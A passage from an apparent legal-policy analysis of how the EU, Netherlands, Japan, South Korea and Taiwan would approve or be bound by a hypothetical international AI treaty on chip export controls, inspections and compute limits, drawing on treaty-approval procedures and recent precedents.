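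The member states could join this convention later. The EU wants 27 votes in the conference of the parties, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the Commission is supposed to propose that the EU empower its members to join as well. Member states can therefore ratify a treaty that falls under the EU's exclusive competence if the EU gives permission. The Kingdom would then become a party, and the Dutch parliament would presumably have to approve the convention.

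The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In mid-October 2026, only the EU had ratified it and twenty states had signed without ratifying, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Japan, which signed in February 2025, is one of the twenty. The database entry doesn't list the Netherlands or South Korea. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no change for the convention in November.

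By joining without its member states, the EU has also made it a little harder for the convention to enter into force. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and its 27 member states cannot ratify without its permission. The three ratifications required from Council members must therefore come from the other 19, of which 15 have signed. Portfolio, drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests that governments already improve their reputation by signing. If the convention entered into force, the conference of the parties would begin interpreting governments' duties and monitoring how they carry them out.

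The EU declared that the convention applies where the EU treaties apply, and these do not apply in full to Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten, the Kingdom's three Caribbean countries. If an AI treaty followed the same model, the Kingdom might have to ratify it separately for them.

### Three model treaties

The table classifies three hypothetical versions of an AI treaty. These classifications are inferences from the case law, and the Council could make even the first treaty mixed by authorising the member states to join.

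| Treaty | Likely form | Who must approve | National parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls only | EU alone | Council and European Parliament | None |
| Export controls and on-site inspections | Probably mixed, largely by choice | The same, plus the member states that join | The Dutch parliament and up to 26 others |
| Export controls, inspections, a cap on domestic chip production and criminal penalties for some AI research | Almost certainly mixed | The same, plus the member states that join | All 27, if the treaty is to bind every member state in full |

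If the treaty contained only export controls, the Council would decide by qualified majority, and the European Parliament would have to consent. A ban on selling chipmaking machines to states outside the treaty is trade policy, like the refusal to license Werner's oven. Reporting duties and a committee to update the list of machines would be treated as trade policy along with the ban.

The result would be different if only states could join. The EU cannot be a party to the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, although parts of the treaty fall under the EU's exclusive competence. In 2014 the Council, with the European Parliament's consent, authorised the member states to ratify it, and they then followed their own constitutional procedures. A similar chip treaty would need approval in both Brussels and The Hague, which adds a veto point.

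A treaty might combine export controls with on-site inspections. If inspectors only check ASML's shipping records and confirm where its machines have gone, their powers support the export controls and probably fall under the EU's exclusive competence too. If they may also enter any large data centre to count its chips, inspection becomes a separate purpose of the treaty. The EU could probably claim shared competence for that under its internal market powers, so the Council might be able to conclude the treaty without national ratification. But inspectors would need help from national police and courts when a company refused entry, and governments would want to protect their secret sites, so most governments would probably insist on a mixed agreement, which member states must also ratify.

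The closest European precedent is in nuclear inspections. In 1973 Euratom, the European organisation for nuclear energy, and its member states without nuclear weapons together signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency on inspecting their nuclear material.

A limit on how many chips a European factory may make for European customers would most likely fall under the EU's internal market powers, since it is not trade policy. The EU's Chips Act subsidises factories and monitors supply, which falls well short of a power to close them or ration their output, and the Act probably does not give the EU exclusive competence in this field under Article 3(2).

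The criminal clause is harder still for the EU to accept alone. The EU can set minimum rules on a list of serious crimes, and on others if this is essential to enforce a policy it has already harmonised. Unauthorised AI research is not on the list. Denmark does not take part in EU criminal law, and Ireland decides case by case whether to take part. Even if the EU had the power, its ratification might not bind those two countries to the criminal clause, and each would then have to ratify the treaty itself to be bound.

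A mixed treaty does not always have to wait for 27 parliaments. The EU ratified the Paris Agreement in October 2016, before most of its members had. The agreement entered into force a month later, but the Netherlands did not ratify it until July 2017. An AI treaty could also enter into force before every member state had ratified it if its condition for entry into force named the Netherlands but not, say, Belgium, where regional parliaments also vote. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2021 that the Council may wait for the member states to agree among themselves, but the Council does not have to.

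The drafters would need to settle this before they wrote the list of required states. If the list named the Netherlands and the treaty fell within the EU's exclusive powers, the Netherlands could not ratify it without the EU's permission, and until it did, the treaty could not enter into force. A clause that accepted ratification by the EU in place of the Netherlands would solve the problem, but it would also let the treaty enter into force without a vote in the Dutch parliament.

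## How does the Japanese Diet approve a treaty?

Japan would decide on a chip treaty itself, because it belongs to no organisation like the EU that could conclude one in its place. Article 73 of the Constitution lets the Cabinet conclude treaties with the approval of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The Diet has a lower house, the House of Representatives, and an upper house, which changed its English name from House of Councillors to Senate in July 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Upper House to Be Renamed Senate*. The lower house can overrule the upper house on treaties by simple majority. This makes approval easier to get than in most two-chamber parliaments, and governments have often had more trouble over whether an agreement must go to the Diet at all.

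### Which agreements need approval

The Constitution does not define a treaty. The government's definition comes from Masayoshi Ohira, who presented it as foreign minister to the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee on 20 February 1974. The committee had asked his ministry to explain how it handled exchanges of notes, which are paired diplomatic letters that record an agreement with little formality. According to the minutes, in the House of Representatives' *外務委員会議録* (1974), Ohira said an agreement needs Diet approval if it meets any of three tests:

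- Japan would have to pass a new law, or keep an existing one, to comply with it.
- It commits Japan to spending more than the Diet has already authorised.
- It is politically important, because it sets the basic legal relations between Japan and another country or among states in general, and therefore requires ratification.

Japan still applies these Ohira principles. In its reply of 18 August 2026 to the Council of Europe's questionnaire on treaties that bypass parliament, the government lists the same tests in nearly the same words.

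Any other binding agreement is an executive agreement. The Cabinet can conclude it alone, under its constitutional power to manage foreign affairs, as long as Japan can carry it out within existing laws, budgets and approved treaties. An agreement's title doesn't determine whether it has to go to the Diet. Even an exchange of notes has to go there if it requires a new law, and a document called a treaty might not have to.

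The foreign ministry decides which kind of agreement it is dealing with. Japan's reply mentions no right for Diet members to demand the approval procedure, as Dutch members of parliament can for some exempt treaties. Less than two weeks after Ohira's statement, a committee member named Ishino pointed out that an executive agreement could go on binding Japan internationally even if the Diet, on learning of it, was unwilling to approve it (exchange reprinted in Hamamoto, 2001). In *The Current Practice of Making and Applying International Agreements in Japan* (2019), Mori, who ran the ministry's Treaties Division from 2015 to 2017, calls Ohira's formula extremely well crafted but adds that the growing need to manage foreign affairs effectively has put it under pressure.

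### From signature to ratification

Before Japan signs a treaty, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal office, checks the text against Japanese law. The Cabinet then decides to sign, and later makes a separate decision to submit the treaty to the Diet. Japan's reply mentions no deadline for that second decision, so a government can sign and then wait, as Japan has done with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

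Officials brief the ruling and opposition parties before the treaty is submitted. In each house, the committee responsible for foreign affairs questions ministers and votes, and then the full house votes. The committees can attach "supplementary resolutions", the term used in the National Diet Library's *Treaties, Resolutions, Petitions, and Statements of Questions / Written Answers*. A committee might use one to ask for regular reports on inspections, but the resolution would not change the treaty. Mori notes that the Diet also considers treaties in bundles, though an AI treaty would surely be debated separately.

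After the Diet approves a treaty, the Cabinet ratifies it and the Emperor attests the document, which is a formality. These steps can be quick. The Diet approved the Antarctic Treaty on 15 July 1960, the Cabinet ratified it two weeks later, and Japan deposited the instrument on 4 August, according to Yuhikaku's *南極条約*. The treaty entered into force more than ten months after that, because all twelve signatories had to ratify it first.

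Article 73 also allows "subsequent approval" where circumstances require it, so the Cabinet could in principle ratify an AI treaty in an emergency and seek the Diet's approval afterwards. The Constitution does not specify what would happen if the Diet then refused, and other parties to the treaty would have good reason to worry about that.

### Why the upper house can delay a treaty but not block it

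The lower house can prevail over the upper house on treaties because Article 61 of the Constitution extends to them the rule that Article 60 sets for the budget. If the upper house rejects a treaty that the lower house has approved, a joint committee tries to settle the matter. If the committee fails, the lower house's decision becomes the decision of the Diet. The same happens if the upper house takes no final action within 30 days of receiving the treaty, not counting recesses.

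Governments have relied on the lower house's power to approve a treaty alone both when the upper house didn't vote and when it voted no. In May 1960 the lower house approved a revised security treaty with the United States after police had removed opposition members from the building. Mass protests followed and the upper house never voted, but the treaty counted as approved 30 days after the lower house's vote. In 2009 an upper house controlled by the opposition rejected an agreement on moving US marines from Okinawa to Guam, and the lower house's approval prevailed the same day.

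The upper house therefore cannot block a treaty. This matters now because the opposition holds a majority there, as Jiji Press' *Written Questions to Govt Down 90 Pct in Japan Lower House* (2026) reports, while many opposition members of the lower house lost their seats in February. Opponents of an AI treaty would have a better chance of blocking its implementing legislation, since the lower house needs two-thirds of the votes to override the upper house on an ordinary bill.

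The upper house can still embarrass the government. In April 2021 Mizuochi, the chair of its steering committee, protested to the chief cabinet secretary about errors in the text of a large Asian trade agreement (RCEP) that the government had sent to the Diet (Mizuochi, 2021, *議案等の誤りや参議院への説明遅延について*). He also complained that the government had been slow to tell the upper house that an agreement on the cost of US bases would miss its Cabinet deadline. An AI treaty with long technical annexes would give officials many chances to make similar errors in the text.

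### What the calendar costs

The Diet can approve a treaty only while it is in session. A treaty still pending when the session ends lapses unless members vote to carry it over, as they did with the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2016. The 2024 ordinary session ran from 26 January to 23 June, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's *委員会別法律案審議結果* (2024). The lower house would have had to approve a treaty by about 25 May for the 30 days to run out before that session closed. The Diet can also extend a session. In 1960 the lower house voted for an extension and for the security treaty on the same night.

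A treaty also has to share the Diet's schedule with other treaties and bills. For the 2014 ordinary session, the government planned to submit 18 treaties and 80 bills, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *第186回国会（常会）内閣提出予定法律案等件名・要旨調* (2014). In 2017 the Diet approved 20 treaties. The Democratic Party, then the main opposition, supported 16 of them, according to its *平成２９年通常国会（１９３国会）における政府提出法案などに対する民進党の態度* (2017). It voted against three agreements on sharing military supplies and one on nuclear cooperation with India. Opposition parties seem willing to support routine treaties but not contested ones on security, and an AI treaty would probably resemble the second kind.

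Bills go through the same stages as treaties, so a 2026 bill to revise the economic security law gives an idea of the pace. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026), the Cabinet approved the bill on 19 March, and the lower house first debated it 40 days later. It passed the lower house on 19 May and the upper house on 10 June, 83 days after the Cabinet's decision.

Opposition parties can lengthen the wait. In the summer of 2026 they boycotted debates in both houses, and on 6 July the Diet had yet to enact 17 of the government's bills, Adnkronos (2026) reported. A boycott in the lower house postpones the vote that starts the 30 days, unless the majority is willing to vote without the opposition. If the lower house approves a treaty in time, an upper-house boycott cannot stop it.

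If the prime minister dissolves the lower house, the upper house closes too, and unfinished treaties lapse. The Constitution allows up to 40 days for the election and another 30 before the new Diet meets. The government then has to submit the treaty again. The February 2026 election pushed much of that year's legislative work into a special session that ran until late July.

Other agreements show how much a deadline helps. The table's dates come from the Japanese Yearbook of International Law's *Chronological List of Treaties and Other International Agreements Concluded by Japan* for 2021 and 2022.

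| Agreement | Signed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade agreement with the UK | 23 October 2020 | 1 January 2021 | 70 days |
| Agreement with the US on the cost of its bases | 7 January 2022 | 1 April 2022 | 84 days |
| Tax convention with Peru | 18 November 2019 | 29 January 2021 | 14 months |
| Social security agreement with Finland | 23 September 2019 | 1 February 2022 | 28 months |

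The British agreement had to be ready when the UK left the EU's trade arrangements, and the American one replaced an agreement that was about to expire. The agreements with Peru and Finland had no such deadline, and Peru or Finland may have caused part of the delay. If Japan were a required state, a fixed date in the AI treaty would probably lead the Diet to approve it sooner.

### An AI treaty with chip controls and inspections

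An AI treaty might oblige Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, ban training above a computing limit and admit international inspectors to data centres and Tokyo Electron's factories. Such a treaty would clearly need Diet approval, because it meets the test on matters of law. As in the Netherlands, compulsory inspections would need a statute. The training ban would also need one if it carried criminal penalties, because Article 73 bars the Cabinet from creating penalties by order unless a law authorises them.

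The treaty might also meet the other tests. It would meet the spending test if Japan's share of the inspecting body's costs exceeded what the Diet had authorised. It would meet the test of political importance if it required ratification, since it would set basic rules among states on a major technology. Drafters could avoid this test by letting states join by signature alone, but the Diet would still have to approve the treaty as long as it required new laws.

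The Japanese Constitution has no equivalent of the Dutch two-thirds rule for treaties. A simple majority in the lower house could approve the treaty even if it gave an international council a veto over Tokyo Electron's sales. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau is more likely to raise constitutional objections, and it would do so before signature, while the negotiators could still change the text.

Japan could start applying parts of the treaty before the Diet voted on it. According to Japan's reply to the Council of Europe, provisional application is possible within existing laws, budgets and approved treaties, but only if the treaty provides for it. With such a clause, export controls could start before inspections, as they could under Dutch law. In 1973 the government set a precedent for keeping the Diet informed by promising to report promptly to the Foreign Affairs Committee when it provisionally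 applied commodity agreements, such as one on cocoa, that were awaiting approval.

The government made a similar promise about a nuclear agreement with the United States. It would inform the committee's directors if the two countries used an exchange of notes to change the ceiling on enriched uranium supplied to Japan. The Cabinet could probably accept a lower computing limit in the same way, by executive agreement, if the treaty and the Japanese statute both left the figure to be set later. The Diet would then receive a report but not vote on the change, unless members had insisted on a fixed figure in the statute.

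### A looser understanding on export controls

Japan, the Netherlands and the United States might instead agree only to refuse licences for certain machines. A political understanding to do this would create no legal obligation, and the Ohira tests would not apply. The Diet would have to approve a binding agreement if it required Japan to change its export law.

It is less clear whether the Diet would have to approve a binding promise that Japan could keep under existing law. Such a promise resembles an executive agreement, but Ohira's test on matters of law also covers agreements that require Japan to keep a law in place. If Japan made a binding promise to refuse licences for five years, the Diet could not abolish the licensing power during that time without putting Japan in breach. On a strict reading of the test, the agreement would need approval.

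The foreign ministry could avoid the problem by promising only to act under the laws in force at the time. Japan's guidelines on defence cooperation with the United States contain such a clause. When Diet member Yamanaka suggested that the guidelines were politically important enough to need approval, the government could reply that they created no legal rights or duties. That position appears in a collection of official answers, *日米防衛協力のための指針（ガイドライン）* (2021).

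### The 2025 investment memorandum

The government has since used the same reasoning for a far more expensive commitment. On 4 September 2025, Japan promised to finance $550 billion of investment in the United States, in sectors including semiconductors and AI, in return for lower tariffs. Under the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the US president selects the projects on the advice of a committee chaired by his commerce secretary. Japan may decline to fund a project, but it then loses part of its returns, and the president may raise tariffs on Japanese goods to any rate he chooses. The memorandum states that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations.

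The government did not submit its investment memorandum with the United States to the Diet for approval. Free Malaysia Today's *Japan says 'no discrepancies' with US on investments* (2025) reports that Ryosei Akazawa, who negotiated it, said a memorandum is neither a treaty nor legally binding. He expected only 1 or 2 percent of the money to be actual investment and the rest to be loans and loan guarantees. He also said that Japan cannot finance a project that breaks Japanese law, according to The Japan Times (2025).

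Much of the criticism in the Diet came from the Communist Party's Mikishi Daimon. In September 2025 he warned that the public might bear the cost, according to *JCP Daimon* (2025) in Japan Press Weekly, the party's English-language paper. In March 2026 he asked whether the government had to report to the Diet before its talks with Washington, as South Korea's government must report to its parliament under a similar deal. Akazawa, by then economy minister, replied that it did not, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Daimon demands that Japan create system to make own choice* (2026). By that month Tokyo and Washington had announced projects worth up to $109 billion, according to estimates from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

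The government's answer is sound under the Ohira principles, which apply only to binding agreements. But the threat of tariffs gives Japan a strong reason to keep a promise that the Diet never voted on. The United States could seek Japanese chip controls in the same way, and the Cabinet could agree to them without asking the Diet, as long as existing law let it carry them out.

Such an understanding could not replace ratification if an AI treaty named Japan as a state that must ratify it. It would also be less durable. Either government can end the investment memorandum at any time by written notice, whereas the MIRI draft makes withdrawal slow and burdensome.

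## How does the Korean National Assembly approve a treaty?

South Korea's National Assembly has a single chamber of 300 seats, so a treaty needs only one plenary vote. Under Article 73 of the Constitution, the president concludes and ratifies treaties. Article 60(1) lists the kinds of treaty that first need the Assembly's consent. No general statute on treaties adds to these articles, and the executive largely decides which agreements the Assembly votes on. In 2025 it decided that a promise to invest $350 billion in the United States did not need an Assembly vote.

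### Which treaties need consent

The list in Article 60(1) has seven entries, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), a state body, in *CONSTITUTION OF THE REPUBLIC OF KOREA* (1987). The right-hand column below is an inference about an AI treaty with export duties, inspections and a limit on training.

| Treaties that need consent | Would an AI treaty qualify? |
|---|---|
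| Mutual assistance or mutual security | Possibly, if the parties presented it as protection against a common danger |
| Important international organisations | Yes, if it set up a body with powers over its members |
| Friendship, trade and navigation | Arguably, because of the export duties |
| Any restriction in sovereignty | Very likely, if foreign inspectors could enter factories or a council could veto sales |
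| Peace treaties | No |
| An important financial obligation for the state or people | Probably, depending on the costs |
| Legislative matters | Yes, if Korea had to change its laws |

A treaty needs consent if it matches any one entry, so the government could hardly deny that this one needs it. The financial entry could matter more than it first appears, because Article 23 of the Constitution requires just compensation when the state takes private property for a public purpose. If Korea left the MIRI treaty and had to dismantle the factories of Samsung and SK hynix, it would probably owe the companies very large sums.

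Most treaties never reach the Assembly. Asia Business Daily reported in February 2021 that only 707 of Korea's 3,379 treaties, or 20.9 percent, had gone through it. The Ministry of Government Legislation checks every draft treaty and decides whether it needs the Assembly's consent, after considering the foreign ministry's opinion, according to the foreign ministry's *Treaty Making by the ROK*. The Constitution gives Assembly members no right to demand a vote, whereas one-fifth of either Dutch chamber can demand one on some exempt treaties. Members have proposed a general law on treaty procedure in every Assembly, but the bills have failed, partly because the government opposed them. Specialists still study which treaties need consent. Jung and Cho's *Study on the subjects and standards of National Assembly consent*, published by KLRI in 2019, examines this question, mainly for tariff and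 trade agreements.

Under Article 6(1), a treaty has the same effect as domestic law once the government has promulgated it in the official gazette. A Korean court could therefore directly apply a precise provision, such as a ban on exporting a particular memory chip to states outside the treaty. If the treaty left the penalties to each state, the Assembly would still have to pass a statute, because Article 12 allows punishment only under a statute.

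Article 60(1) covers the conclusion and ratification of treaties but does not mention leaving them. On that wording, a Korean president could probably give notice of withdrawal from an AI treaty without asking the Assembly, whereas a Dutch cabinet would need parliament's approval first.

### From the ministries to the plenary vote

Most of the legal checks take place before Korea signs a treaty. The foreign ministry's International Legal Affairs Bureau prepares the Korean text, considers whether Korea needs any reservations, and identifies the laws that the treaty would require. The Ministry of Government Legislation then reviews the text. The vice ministers discuss it at their weekly meeting, usually on a Thursday, and it then goes to the State Council, the cabinet chaired by the president, which usually meets on Tuesdays. The Constitution requires the council to deliberate on every proposed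 treaty, but its view does not bind the president, so it cannot veto a treaty.

After the president has approved the text and Korea has signed it, the government asks the National Assembly for consent. The Foreign Affairs and Unification Committee examines the request and votes on it, and then the full Assembly decides. Article 49 of the Constitution requires a majority of all members to attend and a majority of those present to vote in favour. With all 300 seats filled, at least 151 members must attend, and if exactly 151 do, 76 votes are enough to approve the treaty. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and a tie means rejection. Once the Assembly has consented, the foreign ministry prepares the instrument of ratification and deposits it.

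This procedure has few steps, but the Assembly has no deadline. A Korean committee can leave a treaty untouched for years, whereas the Japanese upper house can delay one for only 30 days. A minority can also delay approval. Under the National Assembly Act, one-third of a committee's members can send a disputed item to a mediation panel for up to 90 days. In the plenary, opponents can keep speaking until three-fifths of all members vote to end the debate.

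The legislative calendar is less of a problem in Seoul than in Tokyo. The president or a quarter of the members can call an extraordinary session, and unfinished business carries over from one session to the next. It lapses only when the Assembly's four-year term ends, next in May 2028.

Korea also has no clear way to ratify a treaty before the Assembly approves it. Its Constitution has no equivalent of the "subsequent approval" in Japan's constitution or the emergency procedure in the Dutch Kingdom Act. In a grave crisis, Article 76 lets the president issue economic orders with the force of law if there is no time to convene the Assembly, and these could perhaps stop chip exports for a few weeks. But the orders lapse at once if the Assembly refuses to approve them, and any president would be wary of using emergency powers after the martial law crisis of December 2024.

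### Can the Assembly change the terms?

The Constitution does not say whether the Assembly can amend a treaty or attach conditions to its consent. Korean constitutional lawyers generally hold that the Assembly must accept or reject the text as a whole. It can record opinions alongside its consent, as it has done with agreements on the cost of keeping American troops in Korea. These opinions put political pressure on the government but do not alter the treaty. If members wanted a reservation, they would have to persuade the government to make it, preferably before it signs the treaty.

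Assembly members have far more control over implementing legislation, which they can amend like any other bill. If an AI treaty required Korea to admit inspectors, the Assembly could specify how inspectors must protect Samsung's trade secrets and which officials must accompany them, as long as Korea could still comply with the treaty. The Assembly could also consent to the treaty but refuse to pass the implementing bill. Korea would then be bound by duties it could not fully carry out, so a cautious government would submit the treaty and the bill together.

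According to the foreign ministry, later changes to a treaty go through the same procedure as the original. That is hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft, under which the council's amendments would bind Korea without a Korean vote. To consent to the treaty, the Assembly would also have to accept this amendment process.

Technical changes can follow a shorter route, using what Korean officials call notice treaties, which the foreign ministry's 2023 handbook on treaty work covers in a chapter. These carry out an existing treaty or adjust its details without changing its substance. The foreign minister can conclude them without going through the State Council and then publishes them in the gazette. An updated list of controlled chips might qualify. A much lower limit on computing power probably should not, since it could prohibit research that the treaty had allowed, but the executive would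 make that judgement.

### The 2012 Act on trade treaties

The Assembly has more influence over trade agreements. On 30 December 2011, weeks after a bitter fight over the KORUS trade agreement with the United States, it passed a law on how the government negotiates and implements trade treaties. The law took effect in July 2012. *Korea's FTA Drive and Enactment of Trade Treaty Conclusion Procedure Act of 2011* (2012), an article in a Seoul law journal, says trade treaties need separate rules because they usually bring major changes to the economic system and affect people's daily lives. Li (2014), in *韓國自由貿易協定締結策略與國內監督程序之發展*, traces Korea's oversight rules to public anger at the executive's dominance and recommends that Taiwan study them. Students there had just occupied the legislature over a trade agreement with China.

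Before negotiations begin, the government must study the economic case, hold a public hearing and give the responsible Assembly committee a plan with the aims, timetable and main issues. During the talks it reports important developments, and the committee can give its opinion. Once the negotiators have initialled a text, the government commissions an assessment of its impact on the economy, particular industries, public finances and jobs. Its request for consent must include the results, an estimate of the costs, measures to help industries the treaty would harm, and a list of the laws that need changing. After the treaty enters into force, the government must evaluate how it is working.

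All this would help members with an AI treaty, because they could learn what a cap on high-bandwidth memory would cost SK hynix while Korean negotiators could still try to change the cap. Under the ordinary procedure, members have no right to such information before signature.

The Act probably would not apply, however, because export controls close markets. It covers treaties that need consent under Article 60(1) and that open markets, either broadly, as a free trade agreement does, or in one sector with an important effect on the economy. The MIRI draft's presumption of approval for AI chip sales between parties would make some trade easier, but it is a weak basis for calling the treaty market-opening, since Korean firms can already sell to most of those countries. The meaning of "trade" in Article 60(1) may well be broader than the Act's definition of a trade treaty, so the treaty could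 need consent as a trade agreement without triggering the Act's duties to plan and report.

The government could still follow the Act voluntarily. It would have good reason to if Korea were a required state, because waiting to start an impact assessment until the Assembly asked for one would delay every other party.

### The $350 billion investment memorandum

On 14 November 2025, Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a memorandum similar to the one Japan had accepted in September. Korea would invest $200 billion in strategic American industries and $150 billion in shipbuilding, and the United States would limit its tariffs on Korean goods to 15 percent. The Korean law that followed includes semiconductors and AI among its priority sectors, according to *South Korea approves $350 billion for US shipbuilding and industry investments*, a Reuters story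 in Baird Maritime.

President Lee Jae-myung's government said the memorandum was not a treaty because it created no legally binding rights or obligations, so Article 60(1) did not apply. The main opposition, the conservative People Power Party, demanded a consent vote, arguing that an investment of this size placed an important financial obligation on the state and people. The ruling Democratic Party replied that ratification would bind Korea when the United States had ratified nothing.

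The government had the better argument on the wording of Article 60(1), which covers only treaties and so excludes a non-binding text, however much it costs. Calling the document a memorandum would not have been enough to exclude it. *PARLIAMENTS AND THE TREATYMAKING POWER* (1986), a survey by the Association of Secretaries General of Parliaments that predates the present Constitution, records that Korea distinguished "treaty", "agreement" and "convention" only by practice. The foreign ministry's guidelines are also based on substance, since they forbid agencies to create legal duties for the state through their own arrangements. But the opposition had a point about the article's purpose, because the Assembly's right to consent is worth little if the government can avoid it by declaring an expensive promise non-binding.

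The government still needed the Assembly's approval to pay for the investments. Korea needed a statute to set up a corporation and a fund and allow them to raise money. Article 58 of the Constitution also requires the Assembly's prior agreement to national bonds and to contracts that create financial obligations outside the budget. On 26 November the Democratic Party introduced a special bill for the purpose.

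The two governments had already agreed to backdate the tariff cut to the first day of the month in which the bill reached the Assembly, according to Chosun Online's *韓国国会で「対米投資特別法」可決 公社設立し3500億ドル投資へ* (2026), a report by the news agency Yonhap. The ruling party filed the bill in late November, which secured lower tariffs from 1 November. The bill then waited for the finance committee to examine it.

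In late January 2026, President Trump threatened to raise the tariffs to 25 percent because Korea's legislature had not enacted the deal. The parties responded by creating a special committee, which approved the bill unanimously after about a month of discussion. On 12 March the Assembly passed it by 226 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions, as reported in The Korea Herald's *National Assembly passes Korea-US strategic investment bill*. That was 106 days after the bill was introduced.

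The opposition never got its consent vote, but the Assembly set some terms. The act limits investment to $20 billion a year and includes protections for the currency market, turning safeguards from the memorandum into legal duties, according to VOA's *한국 국회, 대미 ‘3천500억 달러’ 투자 특별법 통과* (2026). Projects must earn enough to repay principal and interest, and the government may make exceptions for national security or supply chains only if the relevant Assembly committees approve. For other projects, the final version replaced prior Assembly approval with a duty to report in advance.

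On 9 June, the State Council approved the detailed rules, which include 2 trillion won of capital that the government will pay in yearly instalments (김, *한미전략투자공사 자본금 2조…2000억달러 대미투자 시동*, 2026). The corporation opened on 18 June (CNA, *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge*, 2026). On 20 September, The Korea Herald reported that the government would brief the Assembly the following week on the first project (*Gov't to brief Nat'l Assembly on 1st US-bound investment project*, 2026).

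### Avoiding a consent vote on chips

President Lee's party had a majority and could have approved the memorandum as a treaty, so expecting to lose was not his reason for avoiding a consent vote. He chose a form that kept Korea's international commitment loose. The opposition had too few votes to force a consent vote, and the Constitutional Court has refused to let individual members act on the Assembly's behalf to defend its right to consent.

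A president without a majority could have signed the same memorandum but might never have obtained the special act. An understanding on chips could be easier to carry out. If existing law allowed the government to refuse export licences for high-bandwidth memory, it could promise Washington to do so without new legislation or money. The Assembly could question ministers about the promise and demand documents, but its approval would not be required. The foreign ministry might not review the promise either, because Korean guidelines only recommend that ministries ask it to review their arrangements with foreign agencies.

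The January threat probably sped up the special act, since the bill had been waiting in committee and Trump blamed the legislature by name. But the threat cannot explain the whole result, because the US Supreme Court struck down many of his tariffs in February and the Assembly passed the bill anyway. By then the US government was investigating Korea's industrial capacity and had told Seoul that it meant to use the investigation to restore the tariffs, so Korean members of parliament still had reason to fear delaying the bill.

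An AI treaty that named Korea as a required state would give foreign governments a stronger reason to pressure the Assembly. The United States might threaten tariffs to win the Assembly's consent or to block it, depending on whether Washington supported the treaty. China could apply similar pressure because it buys a large share of Korea's memory chips.

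## How could Taiwan be bound without being a party?

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can all sign an AI treaty and then argue at home about whether to ratify it. Taiwan probably could not sign one at all. It has its own government, army and courts, and under its official name, the Republic of China, it has diplomatic relations with about a dozen states. The other three chipmaking states and the United States recognise Beijing as the government of China instead. A treaty that depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan therefore needs some other way to bind the island. (TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan would fall under American and Japanese duties.)

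### Why the treaty could not name Taiwan

The Republic of China held China's seat at the UN until October 1971, when the General Assembly gave it to the People's Republic. Many treaties are open only to members of the UN or its specialised agencies, which rules Taiwan out. Others are open to "all states", but the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the records of most global treaties, follows the Assembly's practice on what counts as a state, and the UN treats Taiwan as part of China. In 2009 Taiwan's legislature approved the two main UN human rights covenants and its president signed the instruments of ratification, but the UN refused to accept them.

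Taiwan responds to such refusals by turning treaties into domestic law. It passed a statute giving the covenants legal force, and the *Act to Implement United Nations Convention against Corruption* (2015) did the same for that convention. A similar act could bind TSMC in Taiwanese courts. But other governments would have no right to insist on compliance, and the legislature could repeal the act without breaking a treaty.

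A friendly government, instead of the UN, could keep the AI treaty's records and accept a document from Taipei. But if the treaty listed Taiwan as a required state, China would be signing a text that called Taiwan a state. Beijing holds that Taiwan belongs to China and that only Beijing may represent it abroad. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could outvote China on this. China might offer to ratify on Taiwan's behalf, but Taipei would reject that, and China has no officials on the island who could let inspectors into a factory.

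Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the treaty's rules without becoming a party. However, their Article I allows only parties to operate AI chips, or factories for making them, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Read literally, it would close TSMC's most advanced plants even if Taiwan followed the rules. A finished treaty would need a clause that treats Taiwan as a party for this purpose once it has accepted them.

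### Four precedents

It is fairly clear what inspectors would need to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical agreement under which every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier, governments report the locations of the chips and the machines that make them, and data-centre chips stay in approved types of facility or in transit between them. At TSMC, inspectors would probably have to list the lithography machines, compare the silicon wafers going in with the processors coming out, and track the shipments.

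Taiwan could unilaterally declare that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and will admit inspectors, as Scher and colleagues propose. This is the quickest route, and China could ignore the declaration. In the 1974 French nuclear test cases, the International Court of Justice held that a public declaration can legally bind the state that makes it, but that ruling is of doubtful use against a government that most states don't recognise. Taiwan already says it complies with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it cannot join, but the convention's inspectors do not check its chemical plants.

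**A separate customs territory.** The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits states and any customs territory with full autonomy over its external trade. Taiwan applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1990 and joined the WTO in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", three weeks after China. Members had agreed that China would join first, which explains much of the twelve-year wait. Taiwan can vote and bring cases against other members, including China. An AI treaty could use the same formula to bind Taiwan to export controls. The formula would work less well for a limit on domestic production or a ban on large training runs, because Taiwan's standing as a customs territory rests on its control of trade.

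The convention on tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific, adopted in 2000, lets a "fishing entity" accept its rules by delivering a written instrument to New Zealand, which keeps the treaty's records. Taiwan did this in 2004 and takes part in the fisheries commission's decisions as Chinese Taipei, alongside China. The rules put observers on fishing boats and let inspectors from other members board them on the high seas. An AI treaty could similarly create a "chipmaking entity" with the same duties as a party. China would probably be more critical of this than of the fisheries rule, because TSMC's factories stand on land that Beijing claims. Only states counted towards the fisheries convention's entry into force, and an entity could join only after that.

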